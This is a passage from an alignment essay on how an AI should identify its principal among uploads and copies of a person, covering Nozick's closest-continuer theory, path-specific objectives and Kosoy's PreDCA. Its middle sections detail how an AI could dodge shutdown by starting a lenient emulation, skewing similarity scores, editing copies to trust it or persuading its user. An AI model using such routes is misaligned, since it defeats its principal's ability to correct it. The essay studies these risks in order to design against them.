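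Suppose each person with full standing may make one copy every 18 years, and the copy gets full standing after 18 years. One person's descendants could then double every 18 years and would pass eight billion after 33 doublings, or about 600 years. If the law measured the 18 years by the copy's own experience, and copies ran at a hundred times normal speed, each doubling would take about 66 days and the whole process less than six years. So the waiting period has to run in calendar time. But a copy at that speed would then live through 1,800 years before it could vote, which is unfair to the copy. Limiting the number of copies would allow a shorter wait.

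None of this would make A1 a principal of Ana's AI, because as A1 becomes less like Ana, her claim to a vote gets stronger but she becomes a worse guide to what Ana wants.

### Whether many identical lives count many times

Kent asks whether running the same life many times is worth more than running it once. He imagines emulations in an isolated computer, with the same surroundings and the same random numbers, so every run is identical. If N runs are as valuable as N different lives, anyone who wants to create valuable lives should copy one scan repeatedly, because that would probably be cheaper than scanning N people. If they are only as valuable as one life, the extra runs waste computing. Bostrom and Shulman lean towards thinking that two runs produce twice as much experience.

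If that is correct, and Dai's villain ran his copies instead of storing them, there would be a trillion beings whose experiences mattered, and a rule that gave them one share in total would ignore nearly everyone. One response to Dai's story accepts this and says that giving the villain what he wanted really would become important. Incentive analysis can't refute that response, but it can show that counting each copy would give the villain a reason to make the copies, and that announcing a different rule beforehand would remove that reason.

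If he made them anyway, the announcement would have failed to deter him, and the copies would have less say because of something their maker did. Keeping to the rule could still deter the next person who considers making a trillion copies, who will look at what happened to the last person who did. Whether that justifies the rule depends on what it denies the copies. Denying them votes makes them less useful to someone who wants power. Denying them protection from torture or forced labour would make them more useful to someone who wants to exploit them, so protecting them from such treatment doesn't conflict with discouraging mass copying.

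## How an AI could exploit a rule that picks the closest continuer

Instead of dividing Ana's authority among several candidates, an AI could give all of it to the one that continues her most closely. The philosopher Robert Nozick developed the theory behind this rule in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). According to the extracts in a blog post, *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010), a later being is Ana only if it meets these conditions:

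- It is a continuer of Ana, meaning that its properties grow out of hers and exist because she had hers.
- It is close enough to her.
- Nothing else at the time is as close. If two continuers tie, neither is Ana.

The causal condition rules out duplicates that arise by chance. Nozick imagines that as you die, molecules elsewhere in the universe happen to fall into the exact arrangement of your brain. The resulting brain would seem to remember your life, but it wouldn't be you because it has no causal connection to you.

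The condition about rivals makes identity depend on what else exists. Suppose surgeons move half of your brain, carrying your whole psychology, into a new body, and the other half dies with your old body. Nozick says that you are now the person in the new body. If the other half survives in your old body, he leans towards saying that you are still the person in the old body and the one in the new body is somebody else, even though the operation on the transplanted half was the same in both cases. Nozick was hesitant about this result and considered requiring the closest continuer to be decisively closer than its rivals.

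### Whether a rival can decide who somebody is

Bernard Williams objected to theories of this sort because he held that whether x and y are the same person should depend only on x, y and the relations between them, a view philosophers call the "only x and y" principle. In the version of his argument that Nozick discusses, a person disappears from one machine and a perfect likeness appears in another, ten feet to the left. If a second likeness had also appeared on the right, neither would be the original. Williams concludes that the one on the left isn't the original even when nobody appears on the right. A footnote by Perry traces this argument from duplication to a paper Williams published in the 1950s.

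Nozick replies with the example of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who left Austria when the Nazis came to power (summarised in Hayman 2010, *Personal Identity as a Social Concept*). If three members reach Istanbul and all the others are dead, the three can call themselves the Vienna Circle. If nine others have escaped to the United States, the nine may be the Circle instead, although nothing about the three has changed.

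Williams called this example weak in a review of the book, and defended the review in a 1982 exchange of letters with David Gordon in The New York Review of Books. Gordon complained that Williams was presenting a philosophers' theory as common sense. Williams allowed that Nozick could be right, but answered that the principle is deeply entrenched in everyday thinking and that Nozick ought to explain why we believe it if it is false. He had also asked why my reason to fear for some future person should depend on whether somebody with a better claim to be me had been killed.

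The Vienna Circle seems a good counterexample to the "only x and y" principle for clubs, but people can decide by convention which club is which. It is less convincing for persons, as Nozick partly admits when he says that we are unwilling to treat our own identity as a matter of stipulation. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends Nozick's view as a real metaphysical theory rather than a convention, one on which facts outside a person help determine who that person is. Noonan thinks one can keep the "only x and y" principle and still hold that persons follow psychological continuity.

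Williams's question about killing is awkward for Nozick's theory, and it also shows a practical danger in building that theory into an AI. If Ana's authority depends on who else exists, an AI that can create or remove candidates can take it away from her.

### How far Ana can choose the measure

Nozick's theory leaves open how to measure closeness. For a ship, the measure might combine original planks and an unbroken history. For a person, Nozick leaves much of the choice to that person. Hayman quotes him as writing, "I have special authority in fixing who I am." Someone who cares about her body more than her memories can give her body more weight.

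Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, explains that our shared concept of a person limits this authority. It leaves a good deal of room for self-definition but doesn't let anyone define herself as, say, a number. Within those limits, people can add characteristics to their measure and change the weights throughout their lives. Their earlier choices guide later ones without dictating them, like precedents in common law.

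Parfit objected to Nozick's requirement that a continuer be close enough. He thought it irrational to care fully about future people up to some line and then much less about someone just beyond it, who differs by a few cells and one small desire. Cooper replies that each person may draw the line for herself, even if it looks arbitrary to others, because she has a pressing reason to draw one. This is a fair answer about what Ana may care about, but it is less helpful to anyone else who has to deal with her. Hayman complains that Nozick writes as though each individual could decide whether she had died, when doctors and courts also need to know.

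A personal measure also leaves open whose measure to use when the candidates disagree. Suppose Ana cared mainly about her memories in January but now cares more about staying in her body. By her present measure she is Ana, but an emulation made from her January scan would still have the old measure and might count itself as Ana. Coburn (1985), in *Personal Identity Revisited*, suggests that there is presumably no fact in such a case about which of them is the original person. An AI that had to choose between their measures would therefore also be choosing which of them is its principal.

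### The scan from January

Suppose a laboratory scanned Ana in January without harming her and stored the file. In October, she discovers that her AI has been hiding losses from her, and she wants it shut down.

Her AI gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 for similarity to Ana as she was in January, and obeys the highest scorer above 0.80. The living Ana scores 0.90, because she has had ten months of new experiences and no longer trusts the AI. An emulation started from the January scan would score 0.99. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has a scale for measuring such similarity.

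As long as the living Ana is the only candidate, the AI has to shut down. If the AI starts the emulation, the emulation outscores her and becomes the AI's principal. The emulation doesn't know about the hidden losses and tells the AI to carry on.

Suppose the AI's objective gives it 10 points for continuing to run with its principal's permission and nothing for shutting down, and that it loses 1 point for starting the emulation. Starting it then leaves the AI with 9 points instead of 0. The AI can follow the rule exactly and still escape Ana's correction, without disliking her or misunderstanding its instructions.

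The rule also counts anything Ana learns about the AI against her, because learning it makes her less like her earlier self. If she discovers a reason to stop the AI, that discovery weakens her claim to the authority to stop it.

Nozick's theory doesn't require such a crude measure. Suppose Ana gives weight w to having her living body and 1 − w to similarity. She scores w + 0.90(1 − w), and the emulation scores 0.99(1 − w). Even a small weight on her body, anything above about 0.083, makes her the closer continuer.

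The result also depends on which stage of the person the AI compares candidates with. Nozick considers following a person step by step, looking each time for the closest continuer of the most recent stage. He also considers comparing every candidate with the original stage, which he says could make a person hop back and forth between bodies. The AI's rule uses the second method. If the AI compared each candidate with yesterday's Ana, the emulation wouldn't be a continuer at all, because it derives from the Ana of January.

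| Measure of closeness | Living Ana | January emulation | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Ana in January | 0.90 | 0.99 | The emulation |
| The same, with a 10 per cent weight on her living body | 0.91 | 0.89 | Living Ana |
| Similarity to Ana yesterday | 0.999 | Not a continuer | Living Ana |
| Similarity to the latest stage that has a continuer, after Ana dies | None | 0.99 | The emulation |

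Comparing Ana with herself yesterday gives the right answer here, but it has the same weakness as in gradual replacement. Someone could alter her slightly every day without her ever failing the comparison. The last row follows another of Nozick's options, which looks for a continuer of an earlier stage if the latest stage has none. This would let Ana survive through a backup, but it would also give her AI something to gain from her death.

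### Four things the AI could influence

The AI could change which candidates exist. Starting one January emulation gives it a more lenient principal. Under the simple similarity rule, starting two identical ones might leave it with no principal, since they would tie at 0.99 and living Ana would score only 0.90. Requiring a decisive margin wouldn't necessarily protect her. If her body counts for 10 per cent of the score, she beats the emulation by only about 0.02. If the rule also required a lead of 0.05, the AI could disqualify her by starting an emulation that had no chance of winning.

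The AI could also influence which candidates survive. Deleting a strict emulation would probably leave a record, but failing to remind Ana about her heart medicine might not. Nozick noticed a related problem with a machine that can transmit a traveller's pattern with or without destroying the traveller. If the destructive setting cost much more, people might choose the cheaper one and arrange to die some other way. He left open whether they would have travelled or merely died.

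The AI could also exploit timing. If it had monthly scans, it could compare the candidates with the last scan made before Ana discovered the losses. It could test her while she was confused after an operation. It might also control how long two candidates overlapped. Nozick thought a person could continue in a new body if the old one lingered for a minute, but not for three years. An AI that expected Ana to die could therefore strengthen the emulation's claim by waiting to start it.

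Lastly, the AI could influence what counts as close. Reducing the weight on Ana's body from 10 to 5 per cent would give the emulation 0.94 and her about 0.91. Raising the minimum score to 0.92 would then exclude her even if there were no emulation. If the AI learned the weights from Ana, it might not need to alter any settings, because it could persuade her over a few evenings that bodies don't matter much. On Nozick's view, she has the authority to change her measure, so the new one would look like her own choice.

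An AI could exploit the rule more subtly by skewing its closeness scores, without creating or persuading anyone. Suppose Ana's sister starts the January emulation, and incomplete records make any score between 0.85 and 0.99 defensible. The AI has a reason to prefer a high score if the emulation is lenient towards it and a low one if the emulation is strict. Each score might look reasonable alone, but the AI would consistently endorse the copies that suit it. An auditor could test for this by giving the AI pairs of candidates that differ only in whether they would shut it down. Willingness to shut the AI down is itself a trait, so the scores within a pair might differ slightly, but the difference shouldn't consistently favour the lenient candidate.

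### Edited copies

A similarity score is especially misleading for an edited copy. Suppose someone changes only the January emulation's willingness to question the AI. The edited copy might still score 0.98, well above living Ana, because the score measures how much has changed, regardless of which traits changed. Nozick's causal condition doesn't help much, since nearly everything else in the copy still derives from Ana.

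If Ana chooses the edit herself, perhaps to relieve grief, there is a good case for treating the result as a continuation of her plans. People already change themselves deliberately. In *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, Barrette (2008) points to religious conversions and reformed criminals, and notes that a person's earlier life can be part of the reason for the later one.

But he also describes a Jewish man in the Holocaust who can save his family only by convincing the Nazis that he is one of them. The man can't lie convincingly, so he decides to become a real Nazi. Afterwards he no longer cares about his family. To Barrette, Nozick's theory seems to imply that such a man remains the same person, because people can change the measure by which they identify themselves. He finds this implausible and proposes that radical changes preserve identity to the extent that they are valuable.

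That addition would be dangerous for an AI to apply, because the AI would have to judge whether an edit had made Ana better, and it might count her trust in it as an improvement. If Ana approved the particular change beforehand, the AI could more easily respect her choice without judging the result. Her consent to having a grief removed, for example, wouldn't cover removing her suspicion of the AI.

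When somebody else makes the edit, the copy's later approval of it proves little. A company could make Ana's emulation fond of the company's products and sure that this was what she had always wanted. Cooper makes a similar point about Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like. If the machine's programmer determines a person's choices as well as her sensations, Cooper argues, the programmer has taken over her self-definition. The company's edit is smaller, but it may change the same attitude that the AI is asking her to judge. To check her approval, someone would need to know what Ana thought before the edit, or restore an unedited copy and ask it.

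An edit by the AI is worse because the AI could design the person who is supposed to correct it. An emulation edited to trust the AI would give it real permission to do anything, and the AI could truthfully report that its principal approved. The safest rule would be that no copy the AI has edited can direct it or widen its powers, however similar the copy is to Ana. This would be hard on someone whose AI had skilfully repaired her emulation at her request, but she could avoid the problem by having an independent clinic do the work.

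The source of an edit should affect a copy's authority, but it needn't affect how kindly anyone treats the copy, and it doesn't settle whether the copy is Ana. Two emulations could be exactly alike after the same edit, even if Ana asked for it in one case and her AI chose it in the other. Only the first emulation would have Ana's permission to act for her.

### Rules about influence, approval and outside judges

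The most direct remedy is to ignore any candidate the AI influenced. This works in the January example, where the AI started the emulation. The emulation doesn't count, so the AI has to obey living Ana. The remedy relies on causal history, as does Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to identify an AI's principal by looking for an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing.

Taken literally, the remedy would disqualify Ana too. Her AI reads her post to her and orders her medicine, so it has influenced her every day for years. It could even influence her more on purpose to disqualify her. The rule would have to be that the AI's influence can never strengthen a new candidate's claim or weaken an existing principal's. That rule would still have gaps. Ignoring candidates the AI created doesn't bring back those it deleted, and the AI could hint to Ana's sister that she should start the emulation.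 The rule would also cause problems in emergencies. If Ana were dying and begged the AI to start her backup, the backup would have no authority over the AI.

Ana could solve that problem by approving the backup in advance. Cooper suggests that people who may branch could write wills saying which branches count, based on the characteristics each person weights most heavily. Ana might write in January that no copy outranks her while she is alive, and that a backup takes over only after two doctors have certified her death. The AI would then have to shut down in October, without needing to measure similarity.

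The drawback of a written directive is that Ana in January would be deciding for later versions of herself, who may know better. If the living Ana can revise the instructions, the AI has a reason to influence her revisions, and if she can't, a mistake made in January becomes permanent. The directive would also miss cases she hadn't imagined, such as her emulation merging with someone else's. Still, it seems the strongest of the simple remedies, particularly if somebody other than the AI helps her write the instructions and keeps the only authoritative copy.

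Outside judges could deal with the cases she missed. Cooper would let courts decide borderline branches, for social reasons if necessary, but not arbitrarily. If one branch had all the characteristics that mattered most to the original person and the other had very few, ruling for the second would be a mistake. A court could also ask who started the January emulation and why, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

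The AI's actions while it waits matter as much as the ruling. If a case takes 60 days and the AI keeps running, even a hopeless claim gives it 60 more days, and six claims in a row would give it nearly a year. If it stops whenever anyone files a claim, a thief with an old scan could cut Ana off from her money. Letting only essential payments continue would help, as it would when two copies disagree, but someone would have to list those payments beforehand. The court would also need evidence that the AI couldn't alter, or the AI might win by controlling the records.

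### Objectives that remove the incentive

Under all these remedies, the AI could still gain from having a more convenient principal. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to train agents without this kind of incentive. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what they want for it and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it. Their main example is the preferences of a recommendation system's users. Who counts as Ana would also fit this description well.

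The method starts with a diagram of causes and effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something if arrows lead from its action to that thing and on to its reward. The informal test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) is whether the agent would care about its effect on that thing if it could choose that effect separately from all its others. Ana's AI would care, because the choice of principal determines whether it keeps running.

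Let a be the action the AI is considering, Z the principal, and U the AI's total reward. An ordinary agent maximises U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is whoever would be the principal after action a. Farquhar and colleagues instead choose a default action d, such as doing nothing, and have the agent maximise U(a, Z_d). The agent then evaluates every action as if the principal were whoever would be the principal after d.

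In the January example, doing nothing leaves living Ana as the principal, and she has ordered a shutdown. If the AI starts the emulation, it now calculates its reward as though she were still the principal. It gets no points for running without her permission and loses 1 point for the cost, so it scores −1 instead of 9, which is worse than the 0 it gets for shutting down.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and earns 10 points, while an agent trained to calculate as though the person will stay on the path takes the long way and earns 1.

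But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. Similarly, if Ana's sister started the January emulation and the similarity rule selected it, Ana's AI would obey it and keep running. Changing the AI's objective removes its motive for creating the emulation but doesn't fix a bad rule for choosing between candidates.

Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues ran a simulation in which people became more interested in the topics a recommendation system showed them. Their method slowed this drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. An AI that chose Ana's news for good reasons might still gradually make her more trusting.

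The AI would also lose any incentive to protect Ana's position. It wouldn't guard her scans against thieves just to stop a stolen scan from becoming its principal. Ana could reward it for keeping the files secure, but she would have to specify that task separately.

The method is also hard to implement. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects it needs, so designers have to simulate the world or make further assumptions. The default must also be realistic. If the AI always assumes that today's principal will remain in place, it will plan badly for a destructive scan that Ana has booked for Monday. Predicting what would happen under a trusted default policy could account for the scan, but it requires a much better model of her life.

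Designers would also have to decide what belongs in Z. If they included which emulations are running but left out the weights in the similarity score, the AI could still gain by changing the weights. They would need to block every way the AI could affect who counts as Ana, including through its evening conversations with her about whether bodies matter.

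## Formal proposals that identify the principal by causal history

An AI can influence which copies of Ana exist and how they score for similarity, but it can't change its own past. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy uses this fact in a proposal called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, or PreDCA. Roughly, the AI looks for someone who could have prevented its creation. An emulation that the AI starts in October could not have done so, however closely it resembles Ana.

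PreDCA also changes what the AI does for its principal, whom Kosoy calls the user. The AI infers from Ana's behaviour what she wants and then pursues it. If she tells it to sell her shares, it treats the message as evidence of what she wants, not as a command. This avoids the danger de Blanc saw in defining a goal over an input signal, because the AI gains nothing by taking over the channel that carries Ana's orders.

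### How the theory decides which programs are running

PreDCA relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Kosoy and Appel developed for AIs that reason about a universe containing themselves (*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*). A hypothesis in this theory, written Θ, is a joint belief about the possible states of the physical universe, Φ, and the possible outputs of every program, Γ. The belief links the two, just as someone who starts a long calculation doesn't know the answer but knows that the number on the screen will match it.

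On this theory, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program answers yes or no and, under some hypothesis, Ana's hall lamp has a 90 per cent chance of being on if the answer is yes and a 20 per cent chance if it is no. The two predictions overlap by 0.3 (0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off"), so the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Kosoy and Appel call the general version of this calculation the bridge transform.

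"Infra-Bayesian" means that when the AI has no basis for choosing one probability distribution, it keeps a set of them and prepares for the worst one.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained to Filan that under the theory, the number of copies of a program doesn't matter. A program running on two servers in two rooms looks like two copies, but it is hard to say how many there are in one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. The theory also implies that there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. Continuity is logical, not physical, so an agent that sleeps and wakes is continuous if its sequence of observations and actions resumes where it stopped.

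The theory implies that a person's identity depends on the mind rather than the body, which is disputed. Under the theory, an emulation that runs the same program as Ana's brain lacks nothing important that the brain has. An animalist would reject that from the start. Kosoy told Filan that people might find this commitment objectionable or liberating.

### Working out what an agent wants

PreDCA also has to distinguish agents from other programs. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. For a program H and a utility function U, Kosoy's measure is

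g(H|U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as H's policy, judged by U).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10. The AI then subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The utility function with the highest value of g − K is the best guess at what H wants, and a high value also suggests that H is an agent.

Without the subtraction, a stone would appear highly skilled at staying exactly where it is. Its behaviour fits that goal perfectly, but the bits needed to describe the goal cancel the bits gained from the fit.

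One critic pointed out that the subtraction may fail for a long life. Suppose Ana makes n yes-or-no choices, and describing her brain takes B bits. If all policies are equally likely, the goal "do exactly what this brain would do" has a g of n, so it scores n − B. The score grows with every choice, and the AI might conclude that Ana's only goal is to behave like Ana. Kosoy and Appel suggest giving simple policies more weight, which seems to answer the objection. The policy of copying Ana's brain would then have a probability of about 2⁻ᴮ, so g could hardly exceed B and the useless goal would score about zero.

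### Precursors

Let G be the AI and H another agent in the universe that Θ describes. H is a precursor of G if there is some policy σ such that, had H followed σ, G's source code would not have run.

Ana is a precursor if she ordered the AI, because she could have cancelled the order. The engineers who built it are also precursors, and a cat that could have chewed through the power cable may be one too. PreDCA therefore adds a step in which the AI classifies precursors as benign (humans), irrelevant (animals and earlier AIs) or malign (anything else).

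The malign group is there because an AI that prefers simple hypotheses may come to believe that an alien intelligence is simulating it. An ordinary hypothesis needs a long description of where the AI is in the universe, and simulators could arrange for a shorter one. Kosoy told Filan that this might save a hundred bits, which would make the simulation hypothesis 2¹⁰⁰ times more likely at the outset. The simulators could then attack by feeding the AI false predictions until it did something irreversible. Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes much of the simulators' advantage, and PreDCA discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.

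In the assistance step, the AI combines the utility functions of the human precursors and acts on the result. Since different hypotheses may contain different people, it also has to combine the results across hypotheses. It could put them on a common scale or use a vote among the hypotheses, with weights proportional to their prior probabilities.

An agent whose existence depends on what G does can't be a precursor. The AI lists the running programs without assuming anything about its own policy. The list excludes any program that runs only if the AI chooses to start it, because the hypothesis alone doesn't establish that the program runs. A newly invented agent therefore couldn't become the user, so the AI would lose the motive it had in the January-scan model for starting an emulation.

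### Finding the user among the precursors

Combining the wishes of every human precursor would make the AI serve very many people. To single out Ana, Kosoy proposes looking for the precursor in closest contact with the AI.

She measures contact by mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the AI displays one of four symbols at random, so that the symbol carries two bits. Ana sees the symbol and receives both bits. She tells her sister only whether it was one of the first two, so her sister receives one bit. A stranger who is told nothing receives none.

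The AI looks for agents that its actions can affect and that can affect it in return before some time t. If Ana can reply in two seconds and her sister in an hour, setting t at five seconds leaves only Ana. Kosoy suggests choosing t so that only the user should qualify, and then selecting the agent with the highest mutual information. The flow of information from Ana to the AI is limited because its sensors can't pick up every nerve signal in her brain.

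Kosoy adds that this method still needs the precursor test, since otherwise the AI could create a new agent and make it the nominal user. This would be especially easy with an emulation, because one running on the AI's own computer could read every symbol and reply in microseconds, and so do better than the living Ana on both measures.

The method could also pick the wrong human. If an engineer tests the AI for a month before Ana receives it, the engineer is the closest precursor in its early life. Designers would have to account for the delivery date when choosing the starting point and the time limit.

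### Ana's five cases

Kosoy's outline of PreDCA doesn't work through cases of uploading, so what follows is inference from her definitions. Suppose Ana orders her AI in March, and any scanning, surgery or editing happens later.

Whether an emulation counts depends on which program Ana is. In the theory, an agent's program takes its history of observations and actions as input. If Ana's memories belong to that history, she and a faithful emulation are the same program with different inputs, and that program could have prevented the AI in March. In that case, the emulation is the old precursor running somewhere else rather than a new candidate, even if the AI started it.

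But if the program includes the present state of Ana's synapses, it changes whenever she learns something. Then even the living Ana in April isn't strictly the agent who could have cancelled the order. A brain doesn't come already divided into a program and a history, so someone would have to choose where to divide it, and that choice would determine who counts as Ana.

| Case after March | Is the candidate a precursor? | What remains unsettled |
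|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan | Yes, if it runs Ana's program | Whether her wishes for her own future cover the emulation |
| Harmless scan | Both are, but as one program | Who gets something that both want |
| Gradual replacement | Yes, while the parts preserve the program | When the program has changed |
| Edited copy | No, if the edit changes the program | Whether Ana would have wanted the edit |
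| Replica | No, unless it somehow reproduces her program | How much it reveals about her wishes |

The choice matters less than under other rules, because the AI takes Ana's goals from before the AI existed. Kosoy says that if an AI modifies people, only the unmodified people are precursors, so the AI can't make its task easier by changing what Ana wants. After a destructive scan, the AI keeps pursuing what she wanted in March and doesn't need to decide whether she survived before it acts.

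Dai's villain would gain nothing by making a trillion copies of himself after the AI existed. If the copies' slightly different experiences are only different inputs, the copies all run the same program and count once.

Counting once works less well when the copies have separate needs. Kosoy and Appel define a loss function for a selfish agent, one that cares only about its own experiences. If the agent has several copies, the overall loss is that of the best-off copy. If Ana is selfish in this sense, and the loss is 8 for biological Ana and 1 for her emulation, the overall loss is 1. Reducing biological Ana's loss from 8 to 2 wouldn't change the overall loss, so an AI using this function could look after the emulation and neglect her. This rule resembles Lewis's weak wish, "let at least one of us survive", and would be a poor way to divide Ana's money. Kosoy and Appel call the definition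 somewhat arbitrary, and PreDCA doesn't have to use it.

The results also change if the copying comes first. Suppose a laboratory emulates Ana in January and the emulation commissions the AI in March. The emulation is then a precursor, and the AI has to classify it. If the AI classifies the emulation as an earlier AI, the emulation's wishes are irrelevant. If the emulation doesn't look like a human, an animal or an AI, the AI discards the hypothesis, even though it is true. Kosoy suggests that a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience might help the AI classify precursors, but such a model might not recognise a human who has no neurons and thinks a thousand times faster than normal.

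A company could exploit the same gap by editing the emulation in February and having it place the order. The AI would then pursue the edited wishes, because the precursor test guards against interference by the AI but not against earlier interference by people.

Software updates could reopen the loophole for the AI too. If the AI starts an emulation in May and a June update changes the AI's source code enough to make it a new program, the emulation predates the new AI and could count as its precursor. Designers would need to fix one date of origin and keep it through every update.

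### The cost of fixing the user in the past

Suppose Ana has herself uploaded in October, after years of thought and with her family's agreement. Her emulation might be Ana in every way she cares about, but neither it nor the living Ana could give the AI new goals. If Ana decides in July that owning shares in a mining company is wrong, the AI should sell them only if her wishes in March included acting on what she later came to believe. PreDCA works well for people whose values already leave room for revision, but it could hold others to views they have abandoned.

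Kosoy doesn't seem to think of uploads as lesser people. In an undated comment in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy guesses that the best way to live is probably as uploads in virtual reality. That is compatible with PreDCA, because an AI serving people's earlier wishes would look after their uploads if those people had wanted it to. But the uploads could no longer directly change the decisions they lived under.

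The cut-off matters most when Ana wants to stop the AI. Suppose she discovers in October that it has been hiding losses and orders it to shut down. It will obey only if it thinks that shutting down serves the wishes it inferred. If it inferred them wrongly, it may overrule the one person who could tell it so. Kosoy lists this "inherent incorrigibility" among PreDCA's weaknesses. Once the AI is confident that it has identified its precursors, it defers to users only as far as doing so serves their inferred utility function. She thinks good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger, and suspects that corrigibility is too vague an idea to have a clean solution. The weakness is still serious for anyone who wanted to identify Ana so that she could correct the AI.

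Another drawback is what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can want a program to run but can't want it not to run. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe could always show that it is. An agent that prepares for the worst case must therefore assume that any program it dislikes is running, whatever the agent does.

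If Ana wants nobody ever to run a copy of her, an AI bound by the principle couldn't represent that wish. Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. She and Appel argue that the principle might do little harm in practice, because an AI would rarely have a reason to create bad worlds alongside good ones, but they acknowledge that they may have overlooked something. Unwanted emulations seem more ordinary than the cases they consider, because a person could easily have a reason to run them.

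### Published criticisms and Kosoy's replies

Kosoy pointed out a technical flaw in her definition of a precursor. If the AI's hypothesis says that Ana certainly created it, supposing that she didn't create it contradicts the hypothesis, and the formalism returns an empty answer instead of a universe without the AI. The definition could therefore fail to count Ana as a precursor because the hypothesis treats her role as certain. A reader asked why a creator who could have refused wouldn't match the definition. Kosoy replied that the usual way of asking "what if" works only when the hypothesis leaves the matter open. She said that this seems safe to assume about the AI's own future actions, but not in general.

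Kosoy addresses this by considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave open whether Ana placed the order. The AI uses these versions to answer its question, giving more weight to the simpler ones. Kosoy calls the results soft counterfactuals. They seem a sensible fix, but she still lists possible conceptual holes in the definition as one of her main concerns.

In another exchange, about simulated users, a critic suggested that simulators could make themselves look closer to the AI than the real user does, or push the user outside the time limit. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to match everything the AI observes, or the AI will detect the simulation, so it must include the user responding to the AI, and the simulators can't weaken that connection. The critic answered that they could delay the user's signals by making tiny changes where the AI was still uncertain, such as inside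 her brain. Kosoy said that a slight delay would still leave the user within the limit.

Kosoy was more worried about a simulation containing a version of the user too crude to register as an agent. The AI would then overlook the user and might choose a simulator instead. She suggested that the definition might have to admit "coarse grained" agents as possible users. But a replica built from Ana's messages is also a crude version of her, so a definition loose enough to admit a simplified Ana inside a simulation might also admit the replica, unless the replica's late creation or its classification as an AI ruled it out.

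The critic also worried about the shortcuts that an efficient procedure for updating the AI's beliefs would use. Something with its own goals could arise within them and favour hypotheses that subtly misdescribed the user. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges on the correct hypothesis. The critic accepted this, but the reply answers the worry only if someone finds such an algorithm.

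Kosoy has suggested that PreDCA might not need its filter for malign hypotheses. If the AI and the user live in the same universe, can each see what the other sees and start with similar assumptions, they may have to reach similar beliefs. The AI then wouldn't believe in a simulation that the user had no reason to believe in. She notes that a proof of this might also require the two to have similar utility functions. That would make the argument circular, because PreDCA is meant to give the AI the user's utility function.

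### What an unbuilt definition can establish

PreDCA exists only as definitions and sketches. Kosoy and Appel proved that their underlying theory agrees with the standard one in certain simple settings, where a clear boundary separates the agent from its environment. They had not proved limits on how badly an agent would do while learning, and they left alignment protocols for future work. Kosoy had no concrete plan for the classifier, which she said would need ideas from outside computer science.

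A definition at this stage can still show that a rule for choosing a principal doesn't have to reward the AI for creating candidates. It also makes mistakes easier to find, as with the creator who was too certain to detect. It can't show that a trained AI would represent Ana as a precursor, or that any computer could do the calculations. Kosoy told Filan that the difficulty of computing such an agent's decisions depends on the range of hypotheses it starts with. With the most general range, computing them is impossible even in the standard theory.

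The wider research programme was still active in 2025 and 2026. Kosoy gauged interest in a mentorship programme on her learning-theoretic agenda in February 2025 and invited applications for another mentorship in January 2026. In an undated comment, she says she expects a full superintelligence to be easier to align than a restricted system, through a method such as PSI.

Elsewhere, writing for herself and the research group CORAL, Kosoy has said she hopes people will eventually build superintelligence using computational superimitation (COSI). She didn't say there whether COSI keeps the precursor test. When a critic complained that very few people understood its assumptions well enough to question them, she replied that the theory must first be developed much further, and that researchers should test its assumptions against other sciences and on scaled-down models. She would support a global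 moratorium that also bound her own group. Without one, she would not commit to waiting for academic consensus if other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence.

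## Surveys and experiments on which copies people count as the same person

An AI built on Kosoy's theory would count an emulation that ran Ana's program as Ana, even if her family, her bank or Ana herself disagreed. Researchers have asked philosophers, neuroscientists, people who preserve brains and members of the public about cases like hers, and the answers vary a good deal depending on who is asked and exactly what they are asked.

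### Philosophers, brain preservers and neuroscientists

In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers up to 100 questions for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. They invited 7,685 people, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) finished. The questions were very short. One, listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Teletransporter (new matter): death or survival?" The uploading question offered the same two answers for a "brain replaced by digital emulation". Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, choose several or write their own.

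On personal identity in general, 43.7 per cent favoured a psychological view, 19.1 per cent a biological view and 14.9 per cent a further-fact view, while 26.6 per cent gave some other answer. At least 150 of the 705 people who favoured the psychological view didn't say that a teletransported traveller survives, since only 555 people in total chose survival. Some of them may think that psychological continuity needs its normal cause, a working brain. An AI therefore couldn't infer Ana's view of uploading just from her theory of identity.

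Fewer philosophers expected to survive uploading than teletransportation. This may have more to do with doubts that a computer could be conscious than with doubts that a copy could be the same person. In the same survey, only 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and someone who thinks an emulation would not be conscious has a reason to answer "death" whatever their theory of identity. The respondents to the uploading question were also less representative, because only a sixth of the philosophers had to answer it and the rest saw it only if they volunteered for extra questions.

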